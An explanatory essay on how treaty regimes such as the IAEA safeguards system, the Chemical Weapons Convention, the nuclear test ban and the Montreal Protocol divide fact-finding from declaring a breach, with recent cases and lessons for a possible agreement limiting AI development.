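# How treaties decide that a breach has occurred, and what an AI agreement could borrow

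## What a breach finding is and why treaties split facts from judgment

A finding of non-compliance is a formal decision by an authorised body that a party has not met its obligations under a treaty. Treaties that limit what states may build or release need a way to reach such a decision, because a state under suspicion will usually deny the charge and no world government exists to settle the dispute. Most of the experience comes from four regimes. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a working monitoring network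 but has not entered into force. An agreement limiting AI development would need a similar procedure, and its drafters could borrow from all four.

Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019) write in *Compliance and Enforcement*, a review for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that outright violations of the weapons treaties are rare. They warn that a violation can erode the treaty and the security of states well beyond it.

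### From a suspicious event to a response

Getting from a suspicious event to a reaction takes four steps: establishing what happened, assessing it against the treaty, declaring a breach, and choosing a response. A treaty's drafters can assign each step to a different body or leave some unassigned.

Establishing what happened means gathering evidence about physical facts, such as how much uranium a plant holds or what chemical a soil sample contains. Assessing whether it breached the treaty also requires the treaty's text. If some plutonium is missing from a store, the cause may be a weapons programme or a clerk's mistake, and weighing the remaining plutonium cannot show which.

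Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, describes in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) how the agency's staff move from facts to judgment. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspection for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons. When an inspector's observations differ from a facility's records, staff class this as a "discrepancy". If it involves a "significant quantity" of material, they treat it as a possible "anomaly" and report it to the Director General. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In either case the state first gets a chance to explain. Staff therefore apply a standard of seriousness before other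 governments hear of the matter.

Declaring a breach turns an allegation into an institution's official position. The IAEA's examples of non-compliance range from diverting nuclear material to breaking the agreed system of records, so a body that declares a breach has to decide whether the lesser failure deserves the same label as the greater. Revill and colleagues say such judgements depend on how grave the alleged act is, the source and credibility of the allegation, the investigators' tools and resources, and the wider political context. The gravity of the act and the political context have little to do with whether the act took place.

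Responses range from technical assistance to referral, which means sending the matter to another body, usually the UN Security Council, for action. A response can come before a breach is declared. For example, the OPCW's Executive Council can ask a state to correct a situation by a set date based only on a compliance concern, and many problems end at that stage.

Suppose an AI agreement capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model. Electricity records might show that a data centre ran at full load for three months. An inspector could establish that without knowing whether the machines trained one model above the cap, trained several below it, or served customers. Someone would then have to interpret the cap, someone would have to announce the result, and governments would have to decide how to respond.

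### When nobody has authority to declare a breach

If a treaty creates no body to decide whether a breach has occurred, each party judges for itself. An arbitral tribunal stated this rule in 1978 in *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, a dispute between the United States and France over airline routes. It held that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States" unless a treaty or an international organisation's procedures provide otherwise. A state that believes itself wronged may then take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts taken in response to the other side's violation.

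The tribunal required countermeasures to be roughly equivalent to the alleged breach, though it admitted that equivalence can only be judged approximately. It also saw the danger that each reaction would provoke another, and called countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". It added that the justification for countermeasures disappears when arbitration or court proceedings are part of an institutional framework that ensures some enforcement of obligations. The mere existence of proceedings is not enough. On that reasoning, states have grounds to give up self-help when the institution that replaces it can ensure some enforcement, and much weaker grounds when it can only hold debates.

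A wronged party may also turn against the treaty itself, under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, operate and end. The article applies to a "material breach", which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending some or all of it. With more parties, the options are narrower:

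- The other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either in their dealings with the offender or altogether.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own performance towards everyone, if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach radically changes every party's position.

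The last rule exists largely because of disarmament. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the article, gave its reasons in its commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). A state that sees another party secretly arming cannot protect itself by suspending the treaty towards that party alone, because it owes the duty not to arm to all the others too. The Commission therefore let it suspend the treaty towards every party, without first obtaining anyone's agreement. It also chose the word "material" over "fundamental" so that violating an ancillary provision, as refusing to admit inspectors might, could count as a material breach if a party had regarded that provision as essential to carrying out the treaty.

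Yet Article 60 assigns nobody to decide whether a material breach has occurred. The Commission agreed that even a serious breach does not end a treaty by itself, and that a state may not just allege a violation and pronounce the treaty over. Some members thought it dangerous to recognise a right to end a treaty for breach without compulsory recourse to the International Court of Justice. The *Vienna Convention* as adopted has a milder safeguard. The complaining party must notify the others in writing, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months before acting. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If twelve months pass without one, any party to the dispute can start conciliation, though its result is not binding. However, a state that gave no notice can still cite the breach later if another party demands performance, so it can stop complying before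 it makes its case.

Release from the treaty is a poor remedy when the treaty limits arms or dangerous technology, because if enough parties use it, they all resume the conduct they had joined together to prevent. Outsiders also can't easily tell an honest complaint from an excuse. The Commission observed that in many past cases the state denouncing a treaty had other motives and alleged a violation mainly as a pretext. Even sincere governments disagree. According to CESIM and GCSP (2018), a French arms control centre and a Geneva policy institute, one major reason past attempts to resolve alleged breaches failed is that the parties' perceptions of non-compliance can "differ radically". Another major reason they give is loopholes in the law and strategic rivalry between states, which no procedure will fix.

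A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, so drafters can write their own procedure. In the larger regimes, they have mostly done so by creating standing bodies.

### The three usual organs

Most of these treaties have a conference of all the parties, a smaller executive organ of member states that acts between conferences, and a secretariat of permanent international staff under a director-general or executive secretary. The chemical regime is a clear example. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how it works. Trapp advised the convention's negotiators and then worked for thirteen years in the OPCW's Technical Secretariat.

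The Conference of the States Parties has ultimate responsibility for compliance. If a state fails to correct a problem, the Conference may limit its rights and privileges under the treaty. Where prohibited acts could seriously damage the treaty's objectives, it may recommend collective measures, but these do not include force, which is left to the Security Council. The Executive Council oversees compliance from day to day. It consults the state concerned, asks for corrections, and makes recommendations to the Conference. Either body can refer especially grave matters to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council. The Technical Secretariat carries out inspections and gives verified facts to both bodies and to individual governments, which make their own judgments.

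The Chemical Weapons Convention is elaborate, but Trapp finds it "relatively vague" about which body declares a breach. During the negotiations, some governments insisted that each party should assess compliance for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it. Trapp infers from the Council's voting rules that it has the power to do so. He also notes that the Council must consider whether non-compliance has occurred after a challenge inspection, which one party demands at another's site. It is less clear how much room governments still have to reach their own conclusions, but a central finding and self-judgment can evidently coexist.

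The nuclear regime has the same organs under different names: a General Conference, a Board of Governors and a Secretariat. According to UNIDIR's safeguards paper, the IAEA is not a body of the NPT and cannot determine whether a state has kept all its promises under that treaty. Its Board can find only that a state has failed to meet its safeguards obligations, which are narrower and concern declarations, material and access. Drafters who use an existing organisation to police a new agreement should expect a similar gap between what the agreement forbids and what the organisation may judge.

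*Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009) identifies a Secretariat, an Implementation Committee and a Meeting of the Parties in the ozone regime. The committee is weaker than the executive organs of the other regimes because it recommends and the full Meeting decides. The test-ban treaty goes furthest in leaving judgment with governments. Under its text, the Secretariat supplies monitoring data and the parties judge the nature of an event. After an on-site inspection, the Executive Council considers whether a party has failed to comply.

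### The case for the split, and the case against

The plainest reason to separate fact-finding from judgment is expertise. Measuring enrichment or identifying a nerve agent takes laboratories and trained staff, which diplomats on an executive organ lack. Diplomats also answer to governments, whereas Trapp's conditions for a sound process include that secretariat staff take no instructions from any government and use scientifically validated methods. Revill and colleagues add that an international organisation can play its part only if states see it as sufficiently impartial. An inspectorate that also ruled on breaches would risk looking partial in every case, at least to the state it condemned and that state's allies.

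A government will probably also be more willing to admit inspectors who report facts to a council, where it or friendly governments may sit, than inspectors whose report is itself the verdict. No source here measures this effect, but it fits the negotiating record of the chemical treaty, which Trapp reads as showing that states understood the determination of compliance to be a political process.

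Governments also keep the judgment because they have to carry out the response and live with its effects. A finding can lead to sanctions or start a crisis between armed states, and a civil servant in Vienna or The Hague cannot commit governments to either. Even a perfectly accurate secretariat would lack the standing to decide that a minor breach is worth a confrontation.

A political body can ignore good evidence. The drafters of the chemical treaty assumed that the Executive Council would deliberate on the evidence and with the aim of promoting compliance, but a member can vote with an ally whatever the inspectors found. Trapp reports that geopolitical interests have polarised the OPCW's policymaking organs in such disputes. Under the IAEA's Statute, its Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but under the model agreement that the agency uses with NPT members, the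 Board "may" do so when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. In practice, according to UNIDIR, this leaves reporting to the Board's discretion. How much harm a partisan minority can do depends heavily on the voting threshold.

The opposite worry is that the secretariat has too much influence over the judgment. It chooses which discrepancies to pursue, how much weight to give intelligence from governments, and how firmly to word its conclusions. At the IAEA, legal and policy staff help safeguards staff draft the Director General's compliance reports, and the Secretariat can brief Board members on the technical details before they meet. When a report calls a state's explanation "not credible", the Secretariat has already made much of the judgment that is left to the Board. *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay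 2020) treats the extent of such bodies' "agency" and "influence" as an open question, which is fair, since outsiders seldom see the drafting choices through which they exert influence.

Thilo Marauhn, a legal commentator on the chemical treaty whom Trapp cites, proposes a line between finding facts and judging them. Inspectors and the Director-General must relate their facts to the specific concern a party raised, without necessarily predetermining the Council's conclusion. This is sensible but hard to do when a treaty bans a substance outright, because once a laboratory finds the substance in a shell, the Council has little left to decide. The two tasks are easier to separate where the rule depends on purpose or quantity. Drafters can help there by setting thresholds in advance, as the IAEA did with significant quantities. An inspector who applies an agreed number has less room to influence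 the outcome, and a government that rejects the result has to explain why.

Separating facts from judgment also helps when the council is deadlocked. The secretariat reports the facts to individual governments as well as to the treaty's organs, so a state that has to judge for itself can use evidence that others have seen and that neither the accuser nor the accused produced. This is considerably better than relying on rival intelligence claims, though the accused state still escapes formal condemnation.

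| Regime | Who collects facts | Who draws conclusions | Who declares the breach | Where it can go next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | Inspectors of the Department of Safeguards | Secretariat evaluation teams, through the Director General's report | Board of Governors, for safeguards obligations only | All IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly |
| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Technical Secretariat | Secretariat on the facts; Executive Council on compliance | Executive Council, by inference from its powers; the Conference has ultimate responsibility | The Conference; the General Assembly or Security Council in grave cases |
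| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | Technical Secretariat, from monitoring stations and on-site inspections | Each party for itself | No body on monitoring data alone; the Executive Council considers non-compliance after an on-site inspection | The Conference; the United Nations |
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | Secretariat, mainly from the parties' own reports | Implementation Committee | Meeting of the Parties | Stays with the Meeting, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend rights |

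## Giving states the data and leaving the verdict to them: the nuclear test ban

Of the four regimes, the nuclear test ban gives its secretariat the least say over whether a breach has occurred. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, each party agrees not to carry out nuclear explosions, to prevent them anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and not to take part in anyone else's. International staff run a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions.

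The treaty is not in force, so its Executive Council has never met, no party has been able to demand an inspection, and nobody has made a finding of non-compliance under it. It takes effect only after all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

Ratifications from nine states on the list are missing, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty otherwise has broad support, with 187 signatories and 178 ratifying states, according to a count published with a February 2026 statement by Robert Floyd (2026), executive secretary of the treaty's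 organisation, the CTBTO. Canada passed a law to carry out the treaty, but the June 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) still has a note that the schedule containing the treaty "is not in force".

Meanwhile, a provisional secretariat in Vienna has built most of the sensor network. It has certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities, and they are operating.

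### From a signal to a bulletin

The full network has 170 seismic stations, which record waves in the ground, and 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles. Sixty stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, 11 listen for explosions in the ocean, and 16 laboratories analyse samples. Host states own and operate the facilities under the secretariat's authority, and a state can host one without joining the treaty. Forty of the radionuclide stations must also detect noble gases, which can leak from an underground test. The United States wanted that equipment at all 80, but other governments doubted that it was worth the cost, according to *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, part of a US government commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

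Signals go to the International Data Centre, part of the secretariat. Under the treaty's Protocol (CTBTO, 2023), computers there process the raw data, and human analysts check and refine the results. The Centre lists every signal, groups signals from the same event, and publishes a bulletin giving each event's calculated values and their uncertainties. It then applies agreed screening criteria to pick out events consistent with natural phenomena, such as earthquakes, or with non-nuclear human activity. The bulletin shows numerically how far each event meets the criteria.

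When the Centre's staff screen events, they can mark one as looking like an earthquake, but they have no label for a nuclear explosion. Any event left over is one that the criteria did not explain. Under the Protocol, the Centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of the parties.

The negotiators gave governments a good deal of help with those judgements. Every party can get all the data, raw or processed. A party can ask the Centre to run the party's own screening criteria on the bulletins, or to install software that the party supplies. It can also ask the Centre's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, using both the network's data and the party's own. All parties can see the result, but it counts as the product of the government that asked for it, so the experts can help without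 the organisation endorsing a conclusion.

### A question, then an inspection

A government worried by what it sees should first try to clear the matter up, though it does not have to. It can put a question directly to the other state, which must answer within 48 hours. It can ask the Director-General for relevant information the secretariat holds. It can also send the question through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours, gives the other state 48 hours to reply, and tells all the other parties about the exchange. If a second reply still does not satisfy the government, it can call a Council meeting.

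Any party may instead request an on-site inspection straight away, which starts a tight timetable. The request can use data from the network, from "national technical means" (a government's own satellites, ships and sensors), or from both. Some negotiators objected to the national data because only a few states have much of it and might use it selectively, but the United States insisted on allowing it and the others eventually agreed.

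| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours after receiving the request | Director-General acknowledges it |
| 6 hours | Director-General sends it to the state that would host the inspection |
| 24 hours | Director-General circulates it to all parties |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks for an explanation | That state gives one |
| 96 hours after the Council receives the request | Council votes |
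| 6 days | Inspectors reach the point of entry |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors send the Council a progress report |
| 60 days after approval, or up to 130 with an extension | Inspection ends |

FAS's *Article IV*, from the same US commentary, explains that the process is hurried because some traces of a nuclear explosion are short-lived, and inspectors could lose that evidence if they were delayed. An inspection needs 30 votes on the 51-member Council to go ahead. This was a compromise between states that wanted inspections to proceed unless the Council objected and states that wanted the Council to approve them first. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

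After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to stop it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs separate approval from a majority of all members. The team can have up to 40 people, none of them from either state in the dispute. The inspection area can cover at most 1,000 square kilometres and extend no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can bill the requesting state for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or bar it from serving on the Council for a time.

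### What the Council and the Conference may do

The inspectors report their factual findings and how much access and cooperation they received. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft and point out information it thinks is unrelated to the inspection. The Director-General then sends every party the report, along with the requesting and inspected states' own assessments.

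The Council must then "address any concerns" about whether non-compliance has occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. The text does not require it to declare a breach explicitly. It has to conclude only that further action may be necessary. The Council may also take up a party's concern without an inspection and ask a state to correct the problem by a set date.

If the state does not comply, the matter goes to the Conference of all the parties, which can suspend the state's rights and privileges under the treaty. If a breach of the basic ban may damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures that international law allows. It can also bring the issue to the attention of the United Nations, and in urgent cases the Council can do so itself. The treaty does not specify which UN body. Nobody can expel a state from the organisation.

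These penalties look weak against a government that has decided to test. If suspended, it would lose votes, data and the right to demand inspections, which matter less to a state with its own seismologists and satellites. Serious pressure would have to come from other governments, acting on a recommendation they are free to ignore.

### Why the secretariat has no verdict

The US commentary states that the secretariat is "not empowered to recommend or state any conclusions" about a party's compliance with the basic obligations. The treaty does not contain that sentence, but it has much the same effect because it lists the secretariat's technical duties and reserves final judgement to the parties. The US position goes further, holding that only states can judge compliance and that no decision taken at the Data Centre "or elsewhere in the Organization" constrains them. On that reading, a government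 would be within its rights to reject even the Council's view of an inspection report.

The commentary records one proposal that would have given the secretariat more influence. Some governments wanted a mandatory stage of consultation and technical evaluation, ending in a report from the Director-General on which the Council would base its inspection vote. Others feared that this would cause delay. Under the compromise, the Director-General collects the accused state's explanation while the Council is deliberating, and passes on whatever arrives in time, but does not write a formal report.

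The quarrel over national data suggests one motive, though the commentary doesn't give a full account. Governments with strong intelligence services had no reason to let an office in Vienna overrule their own analysts, and other governments distrusted those services' accusations and could hardly want a secretariat that might endorse one. Both groups could accept a secretariat that distributes data without judging whether a breach has occurred.

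Caution is also warranted because a large chemical explosion can look like a nuclear one in seismic data. The parties therefore agreed to a voluntary scheme for notifying one another of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more.

The drawback of this arrangement is that no neutral body can settle what an event was. A state with few experts of its own has to rely on the Centre's help or an ally's reading of the data, and nobody has the authority to clear a state that is falsely accused. Journalists and governments still ask the head of the secretariat what an event was, and in 2026 his choice of words became part of the dispute.

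### Declared tests and disputed ones

North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests since 2006, and the network detected all of them, including the first and smallest, as the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported in April 2026. Floyd's public statements call them tests "conducted and declared by the DPRK". Because North Korea announced the tests, he can call them nuclear without claiming that his staff reached that verdict. He does not call them a breach, and under this treaty they were not one, since North Korea never signed it. These detections are good evidence that the network can detect tests that a government wants the world to know about, but they don't show how the Council would handle a denial.

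The secretariat has been more willing to rule a test out. After social media users claimed that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret tests, the CTBTO published a news item titled "CTBTO detects two earthquakes in northern Iran on 5 October". Floyd was still rebutting the claims in 2026.

Accusations between major powers were harder to deal with. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and accused Russia and China of testing. In a statement the same day, CTBTO Executive Secretary Robert Floyd named no country and said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd, 2025).

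Floyd's next statement showed that this assurance was too broad. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of carrying out secret nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. Floyd replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, but that on 22 June 2020 it had picked up nothing that looked like a nuclear test. He added that later analysis had not changed "that determination".

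In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement to rebut the charge. Then, on 17 February, the US official Christopher Yeaw said the alleged test took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reported. In a second statement that day, Floyd said the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart. He said both were far below the 500-tonne level, and that the network's data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

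JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, sets the two statements side by side. They are compatible, since a faint signal can fail to match a test and still have an unknown cause. But someone who read only the first would probably think the secretariat had cleared China, whereas the second leaves the question open. RIA Novosti's *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026) ran the second under a headline saying the organisation had not confirmed a Chinese test, and reported that Russia's envoy had met Floyd and called the American charge baseless. The second statement keeps much closer to the treaty's division of labour, and China would have had less to quote if Floyd had issued it first.

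He also pointed out that the treaty has mechanisms for disputed claims and smaller explosions, which nobody can use until it enters into force. If it had been in force and both states had been parties, Washington could have demanded an explanation within 48 hours or asked for an inspection. But the two published locations, if accurate, are about 59 kilometres apart, too far for a single inspection area to cover both. And if Washington had waited to request an inspection until the public accusation, more than five years after the event, inspectors would have been looking for traces that had long since decayed.

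The station that recorded the two events is in Kazakhstan, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. China could not have prevented the recording, which is a large part of why the regime can work with a secretariat whose role is so limited. An AI agreement would depend much more on records from inside the accused state's data centres. If that state withheld them, a secretariat limited to passing on data would have little to pass on.

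Governments continue to improve their own detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 1 October 2026) describes an American experiment that used conventional explosives to imitate a nuclear test in an underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. The experiment was meant to help the United States detect the kind of testing it accuses China of hiding. If the results make small events easier to identify, other governments will benefit only as far as Washington shares them.

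## Using a committee to bring parties back into line: the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol routinely judge one another's compliance, whereas under the test-ban treaty each government would judge the data for itself. At their November 2025 meeting, the Montreal parties passed decisions on five governments that had reported exceeding their limits, and declared four more, including Iceland, in breach for sending in no data.

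Parties accused of a breach rarely dispute the facts, because the evidence comes from their own reports. Each year, every party reports how much of each listed chemical it produced, imported and exported. The Secretariat calculates the party's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and compares it with the party's limit. The limits first applied to CFCs, once common in refrigerators and foam. They were later extended to HCFCs, which replaced CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

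### From a letter to a decision

The parties adopted their non-compliance procedure in 1992 and amended it in 1998. A case can start with a written complaint from another party. The Secretariat, hosted by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), handles the complaint under UNEP's *Decision X/10*, the 1998 amendment. It sends the complaint to the accused government, reminds the government after three months if it has not replied, and must pass the file to the Implementation Committee within six months of receiving the complaint.

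The Secretariat can also start a case itself. If it notices a possible breach while preparing its report on the data, it asks the party to explain. If the party does not reply within three months, or if letters and diplomatic contacts do not resolve the matter, the Secretariat informs the Committee. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, described the Secretariat as "highly reluctant" to use this power in the procedure's early years. By 2025 it was routinely sending letters asking parties to explain possible breaches. Finally, a party can report itself if it concludes that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

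The parties elect the Committee's ten members for two-year terms, with a balance between regions. A dispute over one seat left five places empty until July 2026. Members represent their governments and are not there as independent experts. The Committee must identify the facts and possible causes of each case "as best it can", in the words of the 1998 amendment, and look for an amicable solution that respects the treaty. It can collect information inside a country only if the government invites it to. In July 2026 a Secretariat official told members that, as far as he knew, the Committee had never done so.

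The accused party can take part in the discussion but not in writing or adopting the recommendation. The Committee usually words its recommendation as a draft decision for the Meeting of the Parties. The parties have agreed an "indicative list" of measures that the Meeting may choose from:

- **Item A** is assistance, such as money, technology, training and help with collecting data.
- **Item B** is a caution.
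- **Item C** is suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade, production, consumption, technology transfer and funding.

### Saint Vincent's refrigerants

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines reported in February 2025 that its HFC consumption for 2024 was equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, above its limit of 25,280 tonnes. The Secretariat asked for an explanation in July. The government cited rebuilding after a 2021 volcanic eruption, as well as the pandemic and the recovery from it, and proposed a plan to get back under its limit in 2034.

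Most Committee members thought this far too slow, and one suggested 2029, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). The Committee drafted a decision combining items A and B. The country would keep its aid and its good standing as long as it worked towards its limits, and if it failed, other parties might stop supplying it with HFCs. The Meeting declared the breach in November and asked for a new plan.

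UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) records that the government had brought the date forward to 2027 by the Committee's next meeting. The country's consumption for 2025 was already within the limit. The procedure shortened the plan but probably did not cause the drop in consumption, since the government had restricted imports in January 2025, six months before the Secretariat wrote to it. Those restrictions left too little refrigerant for servicing equipment, so the government raised its import quota for 2026. The country may therefore exceed its limit again before consumption settles below it. The Committee accepted this and sent a new draft decision to the parties' November 2026 meeting.

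Other cases are simpler. Zambia reported HFC consumption above its limit for 2024, and the Meeting declared it in breach. Zambia then found that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately, and its corrected figure was within the limit. Israel reported itself for using 4.33 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 against a limit of 1.60. ODP-tonnes weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. Israel had lifted import limits for defence and medical uses during the war. Its use fell to 0.47 ODP-tonnes in 2025.

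### Russia objects, and the Meeting goes ahead

The procedure's first formal submissions came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine told the other parties that they expected to miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. The Committee treated these statements as self-reports, although the governments had mainly wanted more time.

Three of them, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, needed expensive industrial projects but could get nothing from the treaty's own Multilateral Fund because they did not count as developing countries. According to Victor, the Global Environment Facility, a separate body, agreed to pay on the condition that the Committee approved each country's plan. The Committee could only make recommendations, but this condition gave it real influence over a large state.

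The Committee recommended requiring more information from Russia and restricting its exports of the controlled chemicals. Russia objected, especially to the trade limits. The parties normally decide by consensus, but at their Vienna meeting in December 1995 they adopted the decision over Russia's objection, which they noted in the record. Russia stayed in the process, supplied more data and received the money. It stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, nearly five years late, after donor governments had paid through the World Bank to close its plants.

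The outcome would have been much less likely if Russia had been able to block the decision. It would also have been less likely without the money, since Russia could have ignored a reprimand alone with few consequences.

### North Korea and the first suspension

North Korea accepted a similar arrangement in 2020 after exceeding its HCFC limits for 2019. Its plan temporarily allowed higher levels in return for a promise to end production by 2023. The Multilateral Fund had approved a total of $23.6 million for the country, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXII/6*.

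UN Security Council sanctions hindered North Korea's phase-out. Hankyung's *북한, 오존층 파괴물질 감축계획 미이행…"대북제재 때문* reported that the UN's industrial development agency asked for an exemption to deliver equipment for the phase-out, but the request failed. North Korea kept to its plan in 2020 and 2022 but missed its targets in the other years. The figures below, in ODP-tonnes, come from UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/12*.

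| Year | Production allowed | Production reported | Consumption allowed | Consumption reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The 2021 overshoot was trivial, and North Korean officials told the Secretariat that it was a calculation error. But the government never filed a correction and left several requests unanswered. The Meeting cautioned North Korea three times, then in November 2025 suspended all HCFC trade between it and the other parties. This was the Meeting's first use of item C. Committee members who argued for tougher action stressed North Korea's failure to respond as much as the amount of HCFCs over its limit.

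The text describes the suspension as a step to "assist" North Korea in returning to compliance. It is hard to see how it could, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to the country after 2021, and only a few reported small imports from it in 2025. North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable and said that it could not comply while sanctions blocked its aid. Having already used its strongest measure, the Committee went back to offering help in July 2026, when it asked the Secretariat to find a reliable way to communicate with the government and to look into an online workshop.

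### What the declared figures missed

All these cases began with figures that governments had supplied. If factories break the rules in secret, the national figure can look perfectly good.

This happened with CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. It had been banned worldwide since 2010, and parties were reporting almost no production. In May 2018 a team led by scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They inferred this from air samples, which showed the gas disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than it should have.

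The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then found evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. A refrigerator factory owner admitted choosing it because it was cheaper, according to Grist's *Chinese companies apparently broke an international ozone agreement. What happens next?* Laboratory tests confirmed CFC-11 in foam from three of the firms, according to Business Standard's *Act fast against ozone-depleting gas*.

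In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Rigby, Park and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That came to roughly 7,000 tonnes a year. Monitoring stations were too sparse to locate the rest.

When the parties met in Quito in November 2018, they asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and asked every party to enforce the ban and report possible deviations. China inspected factories and publicised its enforcement. The Committee made no finding against China, and the Meeting never declared it in breach. Any party could have filed a complaint under the procedure, but that would have meant accusing a powerful member that was already cooperating.

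Emissions fell quickly, and by 2019 they were back to about their level before the rise. Scientists attributed much of the drop to eastern China. The non-compliance procedure had little to do with it. Outside scientists detected the problem, campaigners found the factories, and the Chinese authorities acted under intense publicity. The EIA concluded at the time that the treaty's compliance system was "not fit-for-purpose".

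The parties have since put some money into closing the gap. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring and another $1.8 million to keep three planned stations running. Atmospheric estimates of HFC-23, a by-product of making one of the HCFCs, also do not match the emissions that governments report. In a 2025 decision on HFC-23, published by UNEP, the parties asked governments to share their estimating methods voluntarily and invited them to examine their own emissions.

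### Why parties come back into line

Supporters say the procedure works because it treats a breach as a problem to solve. Durwood Zaelke, a lawyer who has followed the treaty since it began, told Grist that the usual opening question is "what do you need if you're the violator to bring yourself back into compliance?"

The early record gives this some support. Victor looked at 16 parties that the Committee had invited to explain their persistent failure to report data. Four did not cooperate. Half of those it questioned brought data to the meeting or sent some shortly before. Victor thought that for developing countries, the Fund's payments for collecting data mattered even more than the Committee's questions. Threats also helped when they put funding at risk. The Committee once recommended taking away Mauritania's developing-country status, which would have ended its access to the Fund, and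 the missing data arrived within days.

The sceptical explanation is that most parties had little to lose by complying. Victor found direct influence by the Committee only where parties could correct the problem fairly easily. Most rich countries phased out the main CFCs or halons, a related group of chemicals, faster than the treaty required. The treaty also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, which gave countries a strong reason to join whatever the Committee did. Governments that doubted their own ability to comply had resisted a tougher procedure. The United States proposed an elaborate one in 1987 but became less supportive from 1990, partly because it did not want to be found in breach over its payments to the Fund.

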